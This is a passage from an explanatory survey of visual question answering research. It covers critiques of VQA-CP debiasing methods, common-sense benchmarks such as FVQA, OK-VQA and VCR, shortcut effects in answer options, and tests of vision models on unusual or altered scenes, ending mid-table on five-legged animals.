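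Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether HINT's improvement depended on the human maps. They also tested SCR (self-critical reasoning), a related method that penalises a model if the region most important for the right answer matters even more for a wrong one. They trained both methods on relevant regions, on deliberately irrelevant ones, and on regions with random importance scores. The figures are average accuracies on VQA-CP v2 over five runs.

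| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (Up-Down alone) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, changed on every pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The choice of regions made no significant difference to accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues propose a simpler explanation for the gains. In VQA-CP v2, "no" is more common than "yes" in training and less common in the test set, so anything that weakens a model's preference for "no" will raise its score. HINT raised yes/no accuracy from 41.1% to 65.2% with relevant regions and to 66.9% with fixed random ones.

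To test this explanation, they devised a penalty that contains no information about pictures at all:

L = BCE(p, a) + λ BCE(p, 0)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats each possible answer as a separate yes/no decision. The first term rewards the right answer, and the second penalises any score above zero, even for the right answer. Applying the penalty to a fixed 1% of the training data gave 48.9% accuracy, about the same as HINT and SCR.

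This is strong evidence against the claim that better grounding caused the higher scores, though HINT did improve grounding slightly. When trained on the relevant regions, it had a correlation of 0.102 with the human maps, compared with 0.011 for Up-Down alone and at most 0.057 for the other variants. The region that most influenced the model was among the three most relevant ones for only 29.76% of its correct answers.

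Shrestha and colleagues also dispute HINT's gain on VQA v2. They found a gain only when they trained on the whole dataset. When they used just the examples with human maps, as they had for VQA-CP, HINT's accuracy on VQA v2 fell from 64.4% to 61.3%. They add that a properly grounded model should improve on both the training and the test data, whereas HINT lowered training accuracy on VQA-CP from 84.0% to 73.9%. This argument is weaker, because some pictures don't contain enough information to determine the answer, and a model that gives up a useful prior may then do worse on the training data even if it has learned to use the picture better. The experiment with irrelevant regions doesn't depend on this argument.

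### Exploiting the way the split was made

A few weeks later, *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) criticised how nearly everyone was using VQA-CP. Shrestha and Kanan also co-wrote this paper, so the two critiques are not independent. Its subtitle refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

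Their first complaint was that many methods benefited from knowing how the split was made. Because a group goes entirely into training or the test, answers that are common in one tend to be rare in the other. To show how much this knowledge was worth, they wrote a program that never sees the picture and reads only the opening words of the question. For each question type t, it draws an answer at random with a probability proportional to

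1 ÷ (number of times a was the answer to type t in training)

The program gives only answers that occurred with that question type in training. For "Is there a" questions, which people mostly answered with "no" in training, it mostly answers "yes".

They also trained Up-Down normally and then always used its second-ranked answer at test time instead of its first. A third method, closer to the published ones, paired each training question with a random picture as well as its own, and penalised the model for giving the correct answer with the random picture. The weight λ sets the size of this penalty. The table gives VQA accuracy in percent. The first column is for questions that Teney and colleagues held back from the training data, where the common answers were the same as in training.

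| | Held-back questions, all | Test, all | Test, yes/no | Test, number | Test, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Down | 64.73 | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 |
| Inverted random guessing | 24.35 | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 |
| Favourite answer struck out | 30.90 | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 |
| Random pictures, λ = 12 | 54.24 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 |

Random guessing beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. Up-Down's overall score improved when it never gave its highest-scoring answer. The random-picture method had the best overall score, ahead of the 52.01% listed for learned-mixin with its penalty, but its accuracy on the held-back questions dropped by more than ten points.

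These results show that a high yes/no score on VQA-CP is not evidence that a model uses the picture. RUBi and learned-mixin may have done more than reverse the common answers, since a method could in principle reach the same score by using the picture. But the published gains were concentrated on the questions where reversing the common answers raises the score, so the burden of proof shifted to those who claimed that the methods used the picture better.

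The second complaint was that most researchers tuned settings such as λ on the test set, because VQA-CP has no validation set. This leaks information about the test answers into the model. In the random-picture method, a λ of 12 gave the best overall score, mainly by improving yes/no and number questions, while a λ of 5 was best for "other" questions. Anyone who tuned for the overall score would therefore choose the setting that came closest to reversing the training answers.

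Researchers had openly tuned on the test set and explained why. Ramakrishnan and colleagues pointed out that a proper validation set would need common answers different from those in both training and test, which is hardly possible when the only answers are "yes" and "no". Grand and Belinkov held back a tenth of the training data to decide when to stop training, but found that scores on it did not predict test performance. They still chose their settings on the test set, and published results for many settings so that readers could judge. These papers describe the difficulty fairly, but the resulting scores still don't measure how a model copes with unexpected answers.

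The remaining complaint was about how researchers checked that a remedy did no harm on ordinary data. They usually retrained the model on VQA v2, so the model they checked was not the one they had tested on VQA-CP. Answers in VQA v2 are also more evenly spread, which leaves such methods less to reverse. With λ = 12, the random-picture method lost 10.5 points on the held-back questions but only 2.7 after retraining on VQA v2, so the check missed most of the damage.

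Teney and colleagues wanted to keep VQA-CP, but recommended testing the same trained model on both held-back and test questions, and concentrating on "other" questions, where random guessing scores almost nothing. Some progress remained by that standard. When they trained and tested on "other" questions alone, the random-picture method with λ = 4 raised accuracy from 45.96% to 47.95%, but lowered it by about two points on the held-back questions. This gain is much smaller than the 20 points on yes/no questions, but more believable.

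### Is it a mistake to use a prior?

It is often rational to use a prior. By Bayes' rule,

P(a | q, v) ∝ P(v | a, q) × P(a | q)

so the best answer depends on both the evidence in the picture and how common the answer is. Suppose the picture favours "black" over "white" by 3 to 1, but in training "white" was nine times as common for this kind of question. The combined odds are 3 to 1 for "white", and a system that wants to be right as often as possible should say so. On VQA-CP it would usually be wrong, because the test reverses the frequencies it had every reason to trust. One can object that this is unfair, and that a fall in accuracy proves only that the researchers changed the rules.

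The inventors of these methods largely accepted that a system should have prior expectations. Ramakrishnan and colleagues wrote that it is reasonable to expect a blue sky, so long as the picture can change that expectation. Agrawal and colleagues hoped that future models would fall back on knowledge of the world when the picture left the answer uncertain. They defended the split by arguing that a system that answers for the right reasons should recognise black in a picture even if "white" was more common in training. People have expectations about plates too, but can still see that a plate is black. When a picture is clear, the evidence should favour the right answer by far more than 3 to 1 and outweigh almost any prior.

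This is a good answer for clear pictures. The objection is also weaker when the prior, such as a preference for "no" after "Is there a", reflects only how somebody divided a dataset rather than a fact about the world.

But the objection does limit what a VQA-CP score can show. A low score may mean that a model wrongly ignored clear evidence or that it sensibly relied on a strong prior when the evidence was weak, and the score doesn't show which. The split also changes what models learn. If nearly all the training questions of one type have the same answer, a model can get most of them right without using the picture. A model trained on VQA-CP may therefore depend on the prior more than the same design trained on VQA v2. The plain model's fall from 51.61% to 19.73% is best read as the result of a stress test, and 19.73% shouldn't be taken as an estimate of its accuracy in ordinary use. Grand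 and Belinkov, like Teney and colleagues, recommended less extreme alternatives, with several splits in which the common answers change by different amounts.

### Later tests

Later benchmarks kept the training data unchanged and used test questions for which the usual answer is wrong. GQA-OOD, which Kervadec and colleagues published in 2021, sorts GQA's evaluation questions by whether the right answer is common or rare for that kind of question, and reports accuracy separately for each group. A model can no longer score well by always avoiding the common answer, because it would fail the questions where that answer is right. The benchmark also has a validation set, so researchers don't need to tune models on the test set. Models did clearly worse on questions with rare answers, including models trained with methods meant to reduce reliance on language priors.

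VQA-CE, also from 2021, extended the idea to shortcuts that involve the picture. If a question contains the word "sport" and the picture contains a racket, "tennis" is a good guess even without identifying the activity. Dancette, Cadene and colleagues, whose team included Teney and three of RUBi's inventors, searched the VQA v2 training data automatically for such rules and collected the validation questions on which the rules gave wrong answers. Most methods designed for VQA-CP brought little or no improvement on these counterexamples. This supports the criticism of 2020, since those methods had targeted the link between a question's opening words and its answer, and the gains did not carry over to other regularities.

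Another line of work measured grounding directly. *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (2023) runs a model three times on each question, once with all the objects in the picture, once with only the relevant ones and once with only the irrelevant ones. The model passes if its answer stays the same with only the relevant objects and changes with only the irrelevant ones. Favouring rare answers can't raise this score, as it can with VQA-CP. However, the test requires labels for the relevant objects, and a model may react oddly to pictures with most of their objects missing.

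Building a VQA-CP for the vision-language models of 2025 and 2026 is hard because it requires control over the training data, and these models learn from vast collections of pictures and text. Researchers can instead use pictures that contradict the patterns a model has learned, as Vankadaru and DuTell did with their pirate and eagle. The commercial models they tested mostly gave answers that matched the picture, so a strong learned pattern no longer necessarily overrides clear visual evidence.

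## Questions that need common sense

A system can recognise every object in a picture and still lack the knowledge to answer a question about it. Agrawal and colleagues gave "Does this person have 20/20 vision?" and "Is this person expecting company?" as examples of questions that require common sense. Researchers used "common sense" to mean three different things, and a system can have one without the others.

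### Three meanings of common sense

Answering the question about eyesight requires everyday knowledge that the picture doesn't show and that people seldom state because they assume everyone has it. If the person wears glasses, the answer is probably "no", since people wear glasses to correct poor eyesight.

Answering the question about company requires inferring someone's aims and what will happen next. A second wine glass on the table might be a clue, but to use it the viewer has to know what wine glasses are for and work out why this person has put out two.

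Some papers also counted encyclopedic facts as common sense. *FVQA* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2016) used the term both for the fact that cats can climb trees and for the fact that the Wii is a video game console. A person can have common sense without knowing the second fact, but a system can look it up. KB-VQA, a small earlier dataset, distinguished between the two kinds of knowledge. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024), 1,256 of KB-VQA's 2,402 questions need only the picture, 883 need common sense and 263 need an external knowledge base.

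The computer vision researcher Andrej Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, discussed a photograph that requires all three. According to Eversberg (2024), in *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"*, it dates from August 2010 and shows a presidential aide, Marvin Nicholson, weighing himself in a locker room in Texas while President Barack Obama puts a toe on the scale. Karpathy's list of what a viewer needs begins with seeing that people are standing in a hallway, that some of them are only reflections in mirrors, and that one of them is Obama. To see why the picture is funny, a viewer must also infer that:

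- Nicholson is standing on a scale and reading his weight.
- A scale measures the force on it, so Obama's foot makes the reading too high.
- Nicholson has his back to Obama and doesn't know about the foot.
- The reading will puzzle Nicholson in a moment.
- Obama is doing this on purpose, and the people watching are amused because they know something Nicholson doesn't.
- People do not expect this kind of prank from a president.

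Understanding the picture requires everyday knowledge of how a scale works and encyclopedic knowledge of who Obama is. Most of the rest is inference about what people know and intend. A VQA system could count the people and name the colour of their suits without any of this.

### The 2015 ratings

Agrawal and colleagues tried to measure how much common sense their dataset required. They asked ten workers about each of 10,000 questions on photographs, and whether they believed the question needed common sense. At least six of the ten said yes for 18.14% of the questions. With a low threshold of three workers, the share was 47.43%.

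The workers also chose the youngest age group that could answer each question. They chose toddlers of three or four in 15.3% of responses, children of five to eight in 39.7%, older children in 28.4%, teenagers in 11.2% and adults in 5.5%. The questions rated as needing an adult mostly required specialised facts, such as "Is this a Flemish bricklaying pattern?" Workers thought it would take a teenager to judge whether a man would be likely to get mugged in a dark alleyway, which doesn't depend on specialised facts.

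From these ratings, the team estimated that their best model performed as well as a child of 4.74 years, though no children took part in the study. Agrawal and colleagues said that their data captured only how old people think someone has to be to answer a question, not how old someone actually has to be. They considered the order of the question types more meaningful than the ages.

The calculation is a bigger problem than the ratings. The team described it as an average of the questions' ages, weighted by the model's accuracy on each question. An ordinary weighted average would have come out close to nine, because the average age for these questions was 8.98 and accuracy varied only moderately with age. The published figure makes sense only if they divided by the number of questions, n:

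model's age = (accuracy₁ × age₁ + … + accuracyₙ × ageₙ) ÷ n

This formula would give a model that answered every question correctly an age of 8.98 years. The real model's age of 4.74 is 53% of that, and its accuracy on the validation questions was also about 53%. A blind model with 48% accuracy would get an age of about 4.3, and the adults who scored 83.30% on the test questions would get about 7.5. The "age" is therefore little more than the accuracy score in different units, and so is the model's estimated "degree of commonsense" of 17.35%, out of a possible 31.23%.

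The model's accuracy fell from 61.07% on questions for toddlers to 47.83% on questions for adults. A four-year-old would presumably answer most of the toddler questions and hardly any of the adult ones, so the model did not resemble a child of any age. It probably did fairly well on the adult questions because many of the answers were easy to guess.

### "Why" questions and exact matching

"Why" questions seemed to need the most common sense of any type for which the team published results. On average, 73.56% of workers said a "why" question required it, compared with 15.93% for "how many" and 13.22% for "what color". But "why" questions were rare, and people who saw the picture scored just 21.50% on them, compared with 95.59% on "what sport" questions.

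People did badly because they express reasons in different words. Asked why a woman in a picture has an umbrella, they may answer "rain", "it's raining", "to stay dry" or "so she doesn't get wet", and exact matching counts these as four different answers. If all ten people word the reason differently, no answer can score more than 0.30.

Without the picture, the bag-of-words model scored only about five points lower than people on these questions. A system that understood every scene might have scored no higher than people, so scoring answers by exact match could hardly measure this kind of reasoning.

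Yes/no questions avoid the problem of wording but are easy to guess. On average, 45.32% of workers thought that a question beginning "Is this" required common sense. The bag-of-words model scored 70.34% on these questions without the picture and 70.79% with it, compared with 95.43% for people. A model could therefore score about 70% on questions that seemed to need common sense almost entirely by guessing.

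### Why the systems had so little of it

The standard VQA model of 2015 could learn only from labelled photographs and from pictures paired with questions and very short answers. When someone answered "no" to the question about 20/20 vision, the dataset recorded the answer but not the reason.

From enough such examples, a model might learn to answer "no" to this question whenever the picture contains glasses. It would not learn from this that glasses help people see, so the examples might not help it answer a question such as "Could he read a road sign without those?" A person uses the same knowledge to answer both questions. The fixed list of answers was another obstacle when the answer was a rare name, but not here, because the list included "yes" and "no".

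Wang and colleagues argued that more data of this kind could not solve the problem, because covering general background knowledge would take a prohibitive number of training examples. For example, 1,000 kinds of object make 499,500 pairs whose sizes could be compared, and VQA v1 has only 614,163 questions on all subjects. The argument is weaker for a model that can generalise, since it could learn the typical size of each object and work out the comparisons. But the models of the time were poor at combining familiar concepts in new ways, as the green cones had shown.

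### Looking facts up: FVQA

Wang and colleagues proposed giving systems an outside source of knowledge. Their dataset, FVQA (fact-based VQA), has 5,826 questions about 2,190 pictures, and each question comes with the fact needed to answer it. Each fact has three parts, as in (Cat, CapableOf, ClimbingTrees). About 80% of the questions rely on ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. Another 14% rely on DBpedia, which draws on Wikipedia, and 6% on WebChild, a collection of comparisons such as "trains are slower than planes".

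Volunteers wrote each question by choosing something in a picture and a fact about it, then asking something that required both. For a picture of a dog and a cat, the question might be "Which animal in the image is able to climb trees?" Three people checked the questions, and for 97.6% of them, at least two checkers agreed that common-sense knowledge was necessary.

The team's method translates a question into a database search. An LSTM first assigns it to one of 32 query types, in this case a search for objects in the picture and what they are capable of. The search returns facts such as "dog, playing frisbee", "cat, chasing rats" and "cat, climbing trees". The method then compares the words of each fact, W_f, with the keywords of the question, W_q:

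similarity = number of words in both W_f and W_q ÷ number of words in either

"Climbing trees" matches best, so the answer is "cat". This method can give answers that never appeared in the training data, and it shows which fact it used.

The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the recorded one. The people were allowed to consult books and the internet.

| | All | Answer in the picture | Answer in the database |
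|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, question only | 10.45 | 12.35 | 1.45 |
| LSTM with picture | 22.97 | 26.98 | 4.03 |
| Co-attention, first trained on VQA | 43.14 | 49.93 | 11.61 |
| Database search | 56.91 | 66.32 | 12.39 |
| People | 77.99 | 82.97 | 54.47 |

The database search beat the best ordinary VQA model by almost 14 points. Nearly all of that lead came from questions like the one about the cat, where the answer is something in the picture. When the answer was in the database instead, as with "firefighting" for a question about the use of a fire hydrant, the search was less than one point better. The database had the necessary fact in these cases too, but the system had to choose between several plausible answers, and exact matching again accepted only one. People also lost points this way, for example by answering "cooking" instead of "preparing food".

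The method found the recorded supporting fact for only 41% of questions, so it answered at least 16% of questions correctly using some other fact. The design also favoured a database search, because volunteers wrote the questions from facts in the same databases that the method searched. Real users would ask about things that no such database contains.

### Questions without a matching database: OK-VQA

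*OK-VQA* (Marino, Rastegari and colleagues, 2019) removed this advantage by letting workers write the questions freely. As with VQA v1, the workers had to fool a "smart robot", but their questions also had to require outside knowledge. One question asks which American president people associate with the stuffed animal in the picture. The system has to recognise a teddy bear and know that it was named after Theodore Roosevelt.

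Many of the questions did not meet the requirement, so the researchers went through 86,700 by hand and kept 34,921. They then discarded questions whose most common answer was already the answer to five others, to prevent guesses such as "winter" for every question about the season. This left 14,055 questions, some about everyday life and others about encyclopedic facts from history, science or brands.

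MUTAN, a bilinear pooling model from 2017, scored 26.41% on OK-VQA, and a model that didn't see the images scored 14.93%. The best entry in the 2018 VQA challenge scored 72.41% on VQA v2. Both benchmarks used VQA accuracy, although OK-VQA had only five answers per question, so each was counted twice.

ArticleNet was designed to supply the missing knowledge from Wikipedia. It searches for articles using words from the question and the names of things that image classifiers recognise in the picture, then selects the most relevant sentences from them. On its own it scored only 5.28%, but adding its sentences to MUTAN raised MUTAN's score to 27.84%. When asked how many chromosomes humans have, MUTAN alone answered "3", and with Wikipedia it answered "23". The sentences added five points on questions about brands and about four on science and technology, but slightly lowered the score on plants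 and animals. Even choosing the better of MUTAN's and ArticleNet's answers for every question would have given only 28.47%, so the difficulty was in finding the right passage and extracting the answer from it.

A shortage of training examples probably contributed to the low scores, along with the lack of knowledge. The training set had just 9,009 questions, and the limit on common answers meant that models saw few examples of any one answer. A classifier that chooses from a fixed list would struggle with so few examples even if the questions were only about colours. But better image recognition made little difference. Replacing a small ResNet with a much larger one raised MUTAN's score by less than three points.

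The Allen Institute for AI's *OK-VQA* page lists a successor, A-OKVQA, whose questions require other types of knowledge and whose training answers come with written reasons.

### Aims, feelings and reasons: VCR

FVQA and OK-VQA mostly tested facts that hold in general. Other questions, such as why one person in a scene is pointing at another, require a system to interpret that particular scene. *From Recognition to Cognition* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset of such questions, Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), with 290,000 questions about 110,000 film stills. OK-VQA and VCR are better understood as tests of different abilities, because a system could know every fact in Wikipedia and still misread what someone in a film intends. A survey, *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), instead presents VCR as the next step up from OK-VQA.

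About 38% of VCR's questions ask for explanations, 24% are about activities and 13% about what happened before or will happen next. In one still, a waitress is bringing food to three customers in a diner. One of them looks at her and points at another customer. A viewer can infer that he is telling her who ordered the pancakes.

The team avoided exact matching by using multiple choice. A model first chooses one of four answers, each a full phrase or sentence, and then one of four reasons for the right answer. This created another problem, since people who invent wrong options tend to write them in a recognisably different style. Zellers and colleagues therefore reused each right answer as a wrong option for three other questions, so that any given answer is right one time in four. To match the question qᵢ, whose right answer is rᵢ, with another question's answer rⱼ, they calculated

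w = log P_rel(qᵢ, rⱼ) + λ log(1 − P_sim(rᵢ, rⱼ))

P_rel is a language model's estimate of how well the answer fits the question, and P_sim estimates how close the answer is in meaning to the right one. A high w means that the answer sounds relevant but is wrong. The program chose the combination of questions and answers with the highest total w. The researchers tuned λ, which sets the balance between making answers relevant and making them wrong, so that people would still get over 90% right.

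The table gives the percentage of correct choices on the test set. BERT is a language model that Google pretrained on a large amount of text, and R2C is the team's model, which combines BERT's word representations with image features. The human figures come from majority votes of five workers on 200 questions, so a single person would probably score somewhat lower.

| | Answer | Reason | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
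| Random choice | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.2 |
| BERT, options only | 27.7 | 26.2 | 7.3 |
| BERT, question and options | 53.9 | 64.5 | 35.0 |
| Best model designed for VQA | 46.2 | 36.8 | 17.2 |
| R2C | 65.1 | 67.3 | 44.0 |
| People | 91.0 | 93.0 | 85.0 |

Reusing the answers worked as intended. BERT did barely better than chance when it had only the options. When it also had the question, it beat every VQA model, even though it was not given the picture. R2C beat BERT by 11 points on answers but by less than three on reasons.

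The second step was meant to test whether a model was right for the right reasons. R2C's score for getting both steps right is almost exactly its answer score multiplied by its reason score (0.651 × 0.673 = 0.438). R2C was therefore about as likely to choose the correct reason whether or not it had answered the question correctly. The researchers had trained a separate model for each step, so the chosen reason could not show how the first model had reached its answer. In one example, R2C correctly predicted that a man was about to say how cute someone's children were, but it chose a reason that mentioned a crib, which was not in the scene. The correct reason was that he was being polite about a photograph of the children.

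### Shortcuts in VCR's answers

Reusing answers prevented guessing from the options alone, but left clues in how the options matched the question. Ye and Kovashka (2021), in *A Case Study of the Shortcut Effects in Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, found one in the labels that VCR uses to refer to people, such as "person1". For example, the right answer to "What does person1 think of person2's dress?" is that person1 thinks person2 looks stunning in her dress. Only the right answer repeats both labels and the word "dress". The right answer shared more labels with the question than any other option did in 67.8% of the questions, and the figure for the reasons was 65.2%.

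To test whether models relied on this, Ye and Kovashka replaced labels with pronouns in the right option and pronouns with labels in the wrong ones. "Person2 is going into the store" became "He is going into the store". On questions about one person, the accuracy of four models fell by an average of about five points for answers and six for reasons. R2C's accuracy on answers fell from 64.5% to 58.5%. These changes would hardly affect a person's choices, so the models were evidently using the labels. But they kept most of their accuracy, and some of the loss may be due to the unfamiliar style of the new options.

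In a harsher test, Ye and Kovashka hid the one word in each option whose removal most misled a trained model. The other three models' accuracy on answers fell by about 14 or 15 points. About a quarter of the hidden words were labels for people, and many others were pronouns, articles or punctuation marks. Ye and Kovashka also found that R2C did slightly better with only the three most telling words of each option than with the full text (65.9% against 63.8%). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they used the right answers to select those words, which could itself give the answers away.

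To fix this, they hid random words in the options during training, starting with 30% and hiding fewer as training went on, so that a model could not depend on any single word. This raised one model's accuracy from 68.5% to 69.9% on the original questions and from 63.3% to 65.9% on the altered questions about one person, which narrowed the gap between the two from 5.2 to 4.0 percentage points.

### What pretraining on text changed

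Experiments on VCR also gave early evidence that common sense could come from a pretrained language model such as BERT. When Zellers and colleagues replaced BERT in R2C with GloVe, an older set of word vectors, the share of validation questions with both answer and reason right fell from 43.1% to 18.3%. The best VQA model, which also used GloVe, scored 17.0%, so nearly all of R2C's lead over it came from BERT. Removing the image features lowered R2C's score much less, to 33.8%.

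Text would plausibly help because a model that learns to fill in missing words picks up some common-sense connections. People rarely write that glasses improve eyesight, but they often write about someone who can't read a menu without them, and many stories explain why people do what they do. Pretraining on pictures with captions helped less at first. *Do Vision-Language Transformers Exhibit Visual Commonsense?* (2024) reports that it clearly improved performance on tasks such as image retrieval but did little for VCR. The paper attributes this to the difference between the pretraining data and VCR, and to pretraining tasks that required little reasoning. It also reports that models still relied on shortcuts in the text, especially when choosing reasons.

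The vision-language models of 2025 and 2026 were trained on far more text and no longer lack the facts that earlier systems needed for OK-VQA. GPT-5.1 can answer most of the expert-level questions in MMMU-Pro, which require much more specialised knowledge than the origin of the teddy bear. The new problem is that a model may recall an answer instead of working it out from the picture, as the tests of current models without pictures suggested. This can also cause errors when a picture shows something unusual.

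*Chimera* (2025) tested for this kind of recall in questions about diagrams. The models did worst at recognising what was in the diagram, and about 5% better on questions about relations, background knowledge and reasoning. If they had based their answers on what they recognised, recognition should have been the easiest part. The comparison is not conclusive, because some kinds of question may be easier to guess than others. Karpathy's photograph has a similar weakness as a test today. People have explained the joke online many times, so a model that explains it correctly may have learned the explanation from text.

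Inferences about people in unfamiliar scenes are harder to recall, and recent work on VCR still reports failures. *MMCOMET* (2026) describes a large database of everyday knowledge linked to pictures, which gives a model relevant statements before it answers. In the published examples, models without the database tended to choose reasons that mentioned conspicuous things in the picture. With it, they sometimes correctly inferred what a person was feeling. In one failure, a model chose the wrong reason for a scene of surprise even though the database had supplied the relevant phrase "widens eyes in alarm". These are a few selected examples and give no error rate.

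## Pictures with unusual objects and scenes

The paper that introduced VQA includes a picture of someone with a moustache made of bananas, with the question "What is the mustache made of?" Agrawal and colleagues used it to illustrate a question that people cannot answer from common sense alone. Anyone who sees the picture can answer easily, but a system that relies on what moustaches are usually made of would answer "hair". Such a system describes what a scene normally contains instead of what the picture shows.

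A scene can be unusual because it contains an unfamiliar object, one that the system has rarely or never seen and may have no name for. It can also show a familiar object in the wrong place, like an elephant in a living room, or with a wrong property, like a chicken with three legs or the green safety cone that the plain model of 2016 got wrong. More training data should help with unfamiliar objects. With the elephant and the chicken, what the system has learned about living rooms and chickens misleads it, so training it on more ordinary scenes could even make its answers worse.

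This expectation depends on what the system recognises in the picture, whereas the language prior depends only on the question. The system has no expected answer to "How many legs does this animal have?" until it recognises a chicken. A model has to see the picture to make this mistake, so a blind baseline can't reveal it.

### How an expectation outweighs the picture

Written with odds, Bayes' rule shows when an expectation wins:

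odds after looking = odds before looking × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the picture's features are under one answer than under the other. Suppose nine in ten bananas are yellow and the rest are green, so the odds before looking are 9 to 1 for yellow. The banana in the picture is small and badly lit, and its features are four times as likely if it is green as if it is yellow. The combined odds are 9 to 4 for yellow, a probability of about 69%. A system that outputs its most probable answer will therefore output "yellow", even though the picture itself is evidence for green.

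The picture must favour green by more than 9 to 1 to reverse the answer. A second look would be enough if it gave independent evidence as strong as the first, since 4 × 4 = 16 and the odds would then be 16 to 9 for green. Rarer things need much stronger evidence. If one dog in 10,000 had five legs, the picture would have to favour five legs over four by more than 9,999 to 1.

When a system makes a mistake about an unusual picture, it may have sensibly relied on its expectation because the evidence was weak, or it may have given strong evidence too little weight. The same two explanations are possible for a low score on VQA-CP. Better vision would help in the first case but not necessarily in the second, and much of the later research tried to tell the two apart.

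Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that machines should build causal models of the world that support explanation, rather than merely recognise patterns, and should combine what they know in new ways. Such a system might understand a moustache as something that sits on the upper lip, and so recognise one made of fruit.

### Why ordinary benchmarks missed it

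The COCO photographs show everyday scenes, where the expected answer is usually right, so a correct answer on VQA v1 or VQA v2 doesn't show whether the system checked the picture. If one test picture in a hundred contradicts expectations, a system that gets all of those wrong loses only one percentage point of accuracy. VQA v2 paired most questions with a second, similar picture that had a different answer. This helped less than it might have, because the 22% of questions without a second picture were often those that needed a rare one.

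Unusual photographs are also hard to find, so researchers made their own, first by pasting objects from one photograph into another and later with image generators. Most of the evidence from the 2010s therefore concerns other kinds of system. The evidence on VQA systems comes mainly from individual cases like the green cone and from tests that changed which answers were common, such as VQA-CP.

### An elephant in the living room

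In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) tested object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. They cut an elephant out of one COCO photograph and pasted it at various places in a picture of a living room. One of the best detectors of the time often missed the elephant, and in one position labelled it a chair. The elephant also affected the detection of other objects. With the elephant in some positions, the detector stopped detecting a cup and a book, and in one position it labelled a chair as a couch.

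To measure how common this was, the researchers moved pasted objects across 29 pictures in steps of five pixels. At each position, they matched the detector's boxes with the boxes of the same class in the original picture and calculated

S = total overlap of the matched boxes ÷ max(new boxes − 1, original boxes)

The overlap of each matched pair is between 0 and 1, and the formula subtracts one box to allow for the pasted object. S is 1 if the detections of all the other objects are unchanged, but it fell below 0.5 at 20.6% of the positions. Often this was because the pasted object covered something, but S was still below 0.5 at 4.5% of positions when the researchers excluded every case where the pasted object overlapped an original one.

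One cause is that a detector's description of an object also includes features from its surroundings. Another detector called a partly visible cat a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the cat's bounding box made no difference. When the researchers also blacked out everything inside the box except the cat, the detector correctly labeled it a cat. When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label changed to dog.

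This is good evidence that distant parts of a picture can affect a detector's output, but weaker evidence that the strangeness of the scene caused the errors. Pasting creates abrupt edges that natural photographs don't have. Similar errors also occurred when the researchers copied an object to another place in the same picture, which created no new combination of objects. Some of those errors did seem to come from learned associations between objects. For example, a cow's foot near a television was labeled as a remote control.

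Position may matter more than strangeness for newer detectors too. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for whatever a text prompt names, on street pictures with generated objects painted into them. Whether it missed an object seemed to depend more on where the object was than on what it was. Even when the object was always a robot, the misses clustered in certain parts of the picture.

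### Ice skates on a wooden floor

Image generators made it possible to create strange scenes without visible cutting and pasting. *Breaking Common Sense* (Bitton-Guetta, Bitton and colleagues, 2023) introduced WHOOPS!, a collection of 500 such pictures. Thirty designers each started from a description of two things that belong together, such as Albert Einstein and a notebook, and replaced one of them, for example swapping the notebook for a smartphone. They needed about 25 attempts per picture to make the intended oddity clear and remove any others.

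In the most informative test, the researchers had BLIP-2, a vision-language model, caption 300 pictures, and people judged the captions. The pictures were the strange ones, generated versions without the strange element, and similar real photographs. The captions were right for 89% of both the real photographs and the ordinary generated pictures, but for only 49% of the strange ones. Since the model did equally well on real and generated pictures of ordinary scenes, the drop can't be due to the use of generated pictures. In one case, BLIP-2 described ice skates on a wooden floor as being on an ice rink.

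WHOOPS! also includes a VQA test. A program turned human captions into 3,374 questions, such as "Where are the two walruses swimming?" (answer: "in the jungle"). The researchers had removed questions that a language model could answer without the picture. The best version of BLIP-2 gave the exact recorded answer to 21% of the questions, and scored 57% when answers with a similar meaning were accepted. A version trained and tested without the pictures scored 4% and 24%. These results don't show how much harder the strange scenes were, because the researchers didn't ask matching questions about ordinary pictures.

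A model may also describe a scene correctly and still not know what is strange about it. People judged 95% of human explanations acceptable. The explanations of GPT-3, a text-only language model, were acceptable for 33% of pictures when it was given BLIP-2's captions and 68% when it was given human captions. Better descriptions therefore closed a little more than half of the gap between GPT-3 and humans, and the rest was presumably due to differences in knowledge and reasoning.

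*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) objects that the questions in WHOOPS! are ordinary and don't strongly suggest a wrong answer. Asking where walruses are swimming, for example, does little to steer a model toward "in the sea" if it has already detected the trees in the picture. A more demanding test needs a question with one familiar answer that the picture contradicts.

### Five-legged dogs and four-striped logos

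Counting the parts of familiar things meets that requirement. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a leg to pictures of 91 animals and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, among other changes, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They tested five leading models of early 2025, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. All five answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly. The table gives the models' average results on the test pictures in percent. The last column shows how often they gave the answer suggested by the familiar version or the surrounding pattern.

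| Subject | Change | Right | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One leg added | 2.12 | 94.14 |
| Car and shoe logos | Points, stripes or curves changed | 6.13 | 92.99 |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.25 | 88.92 |
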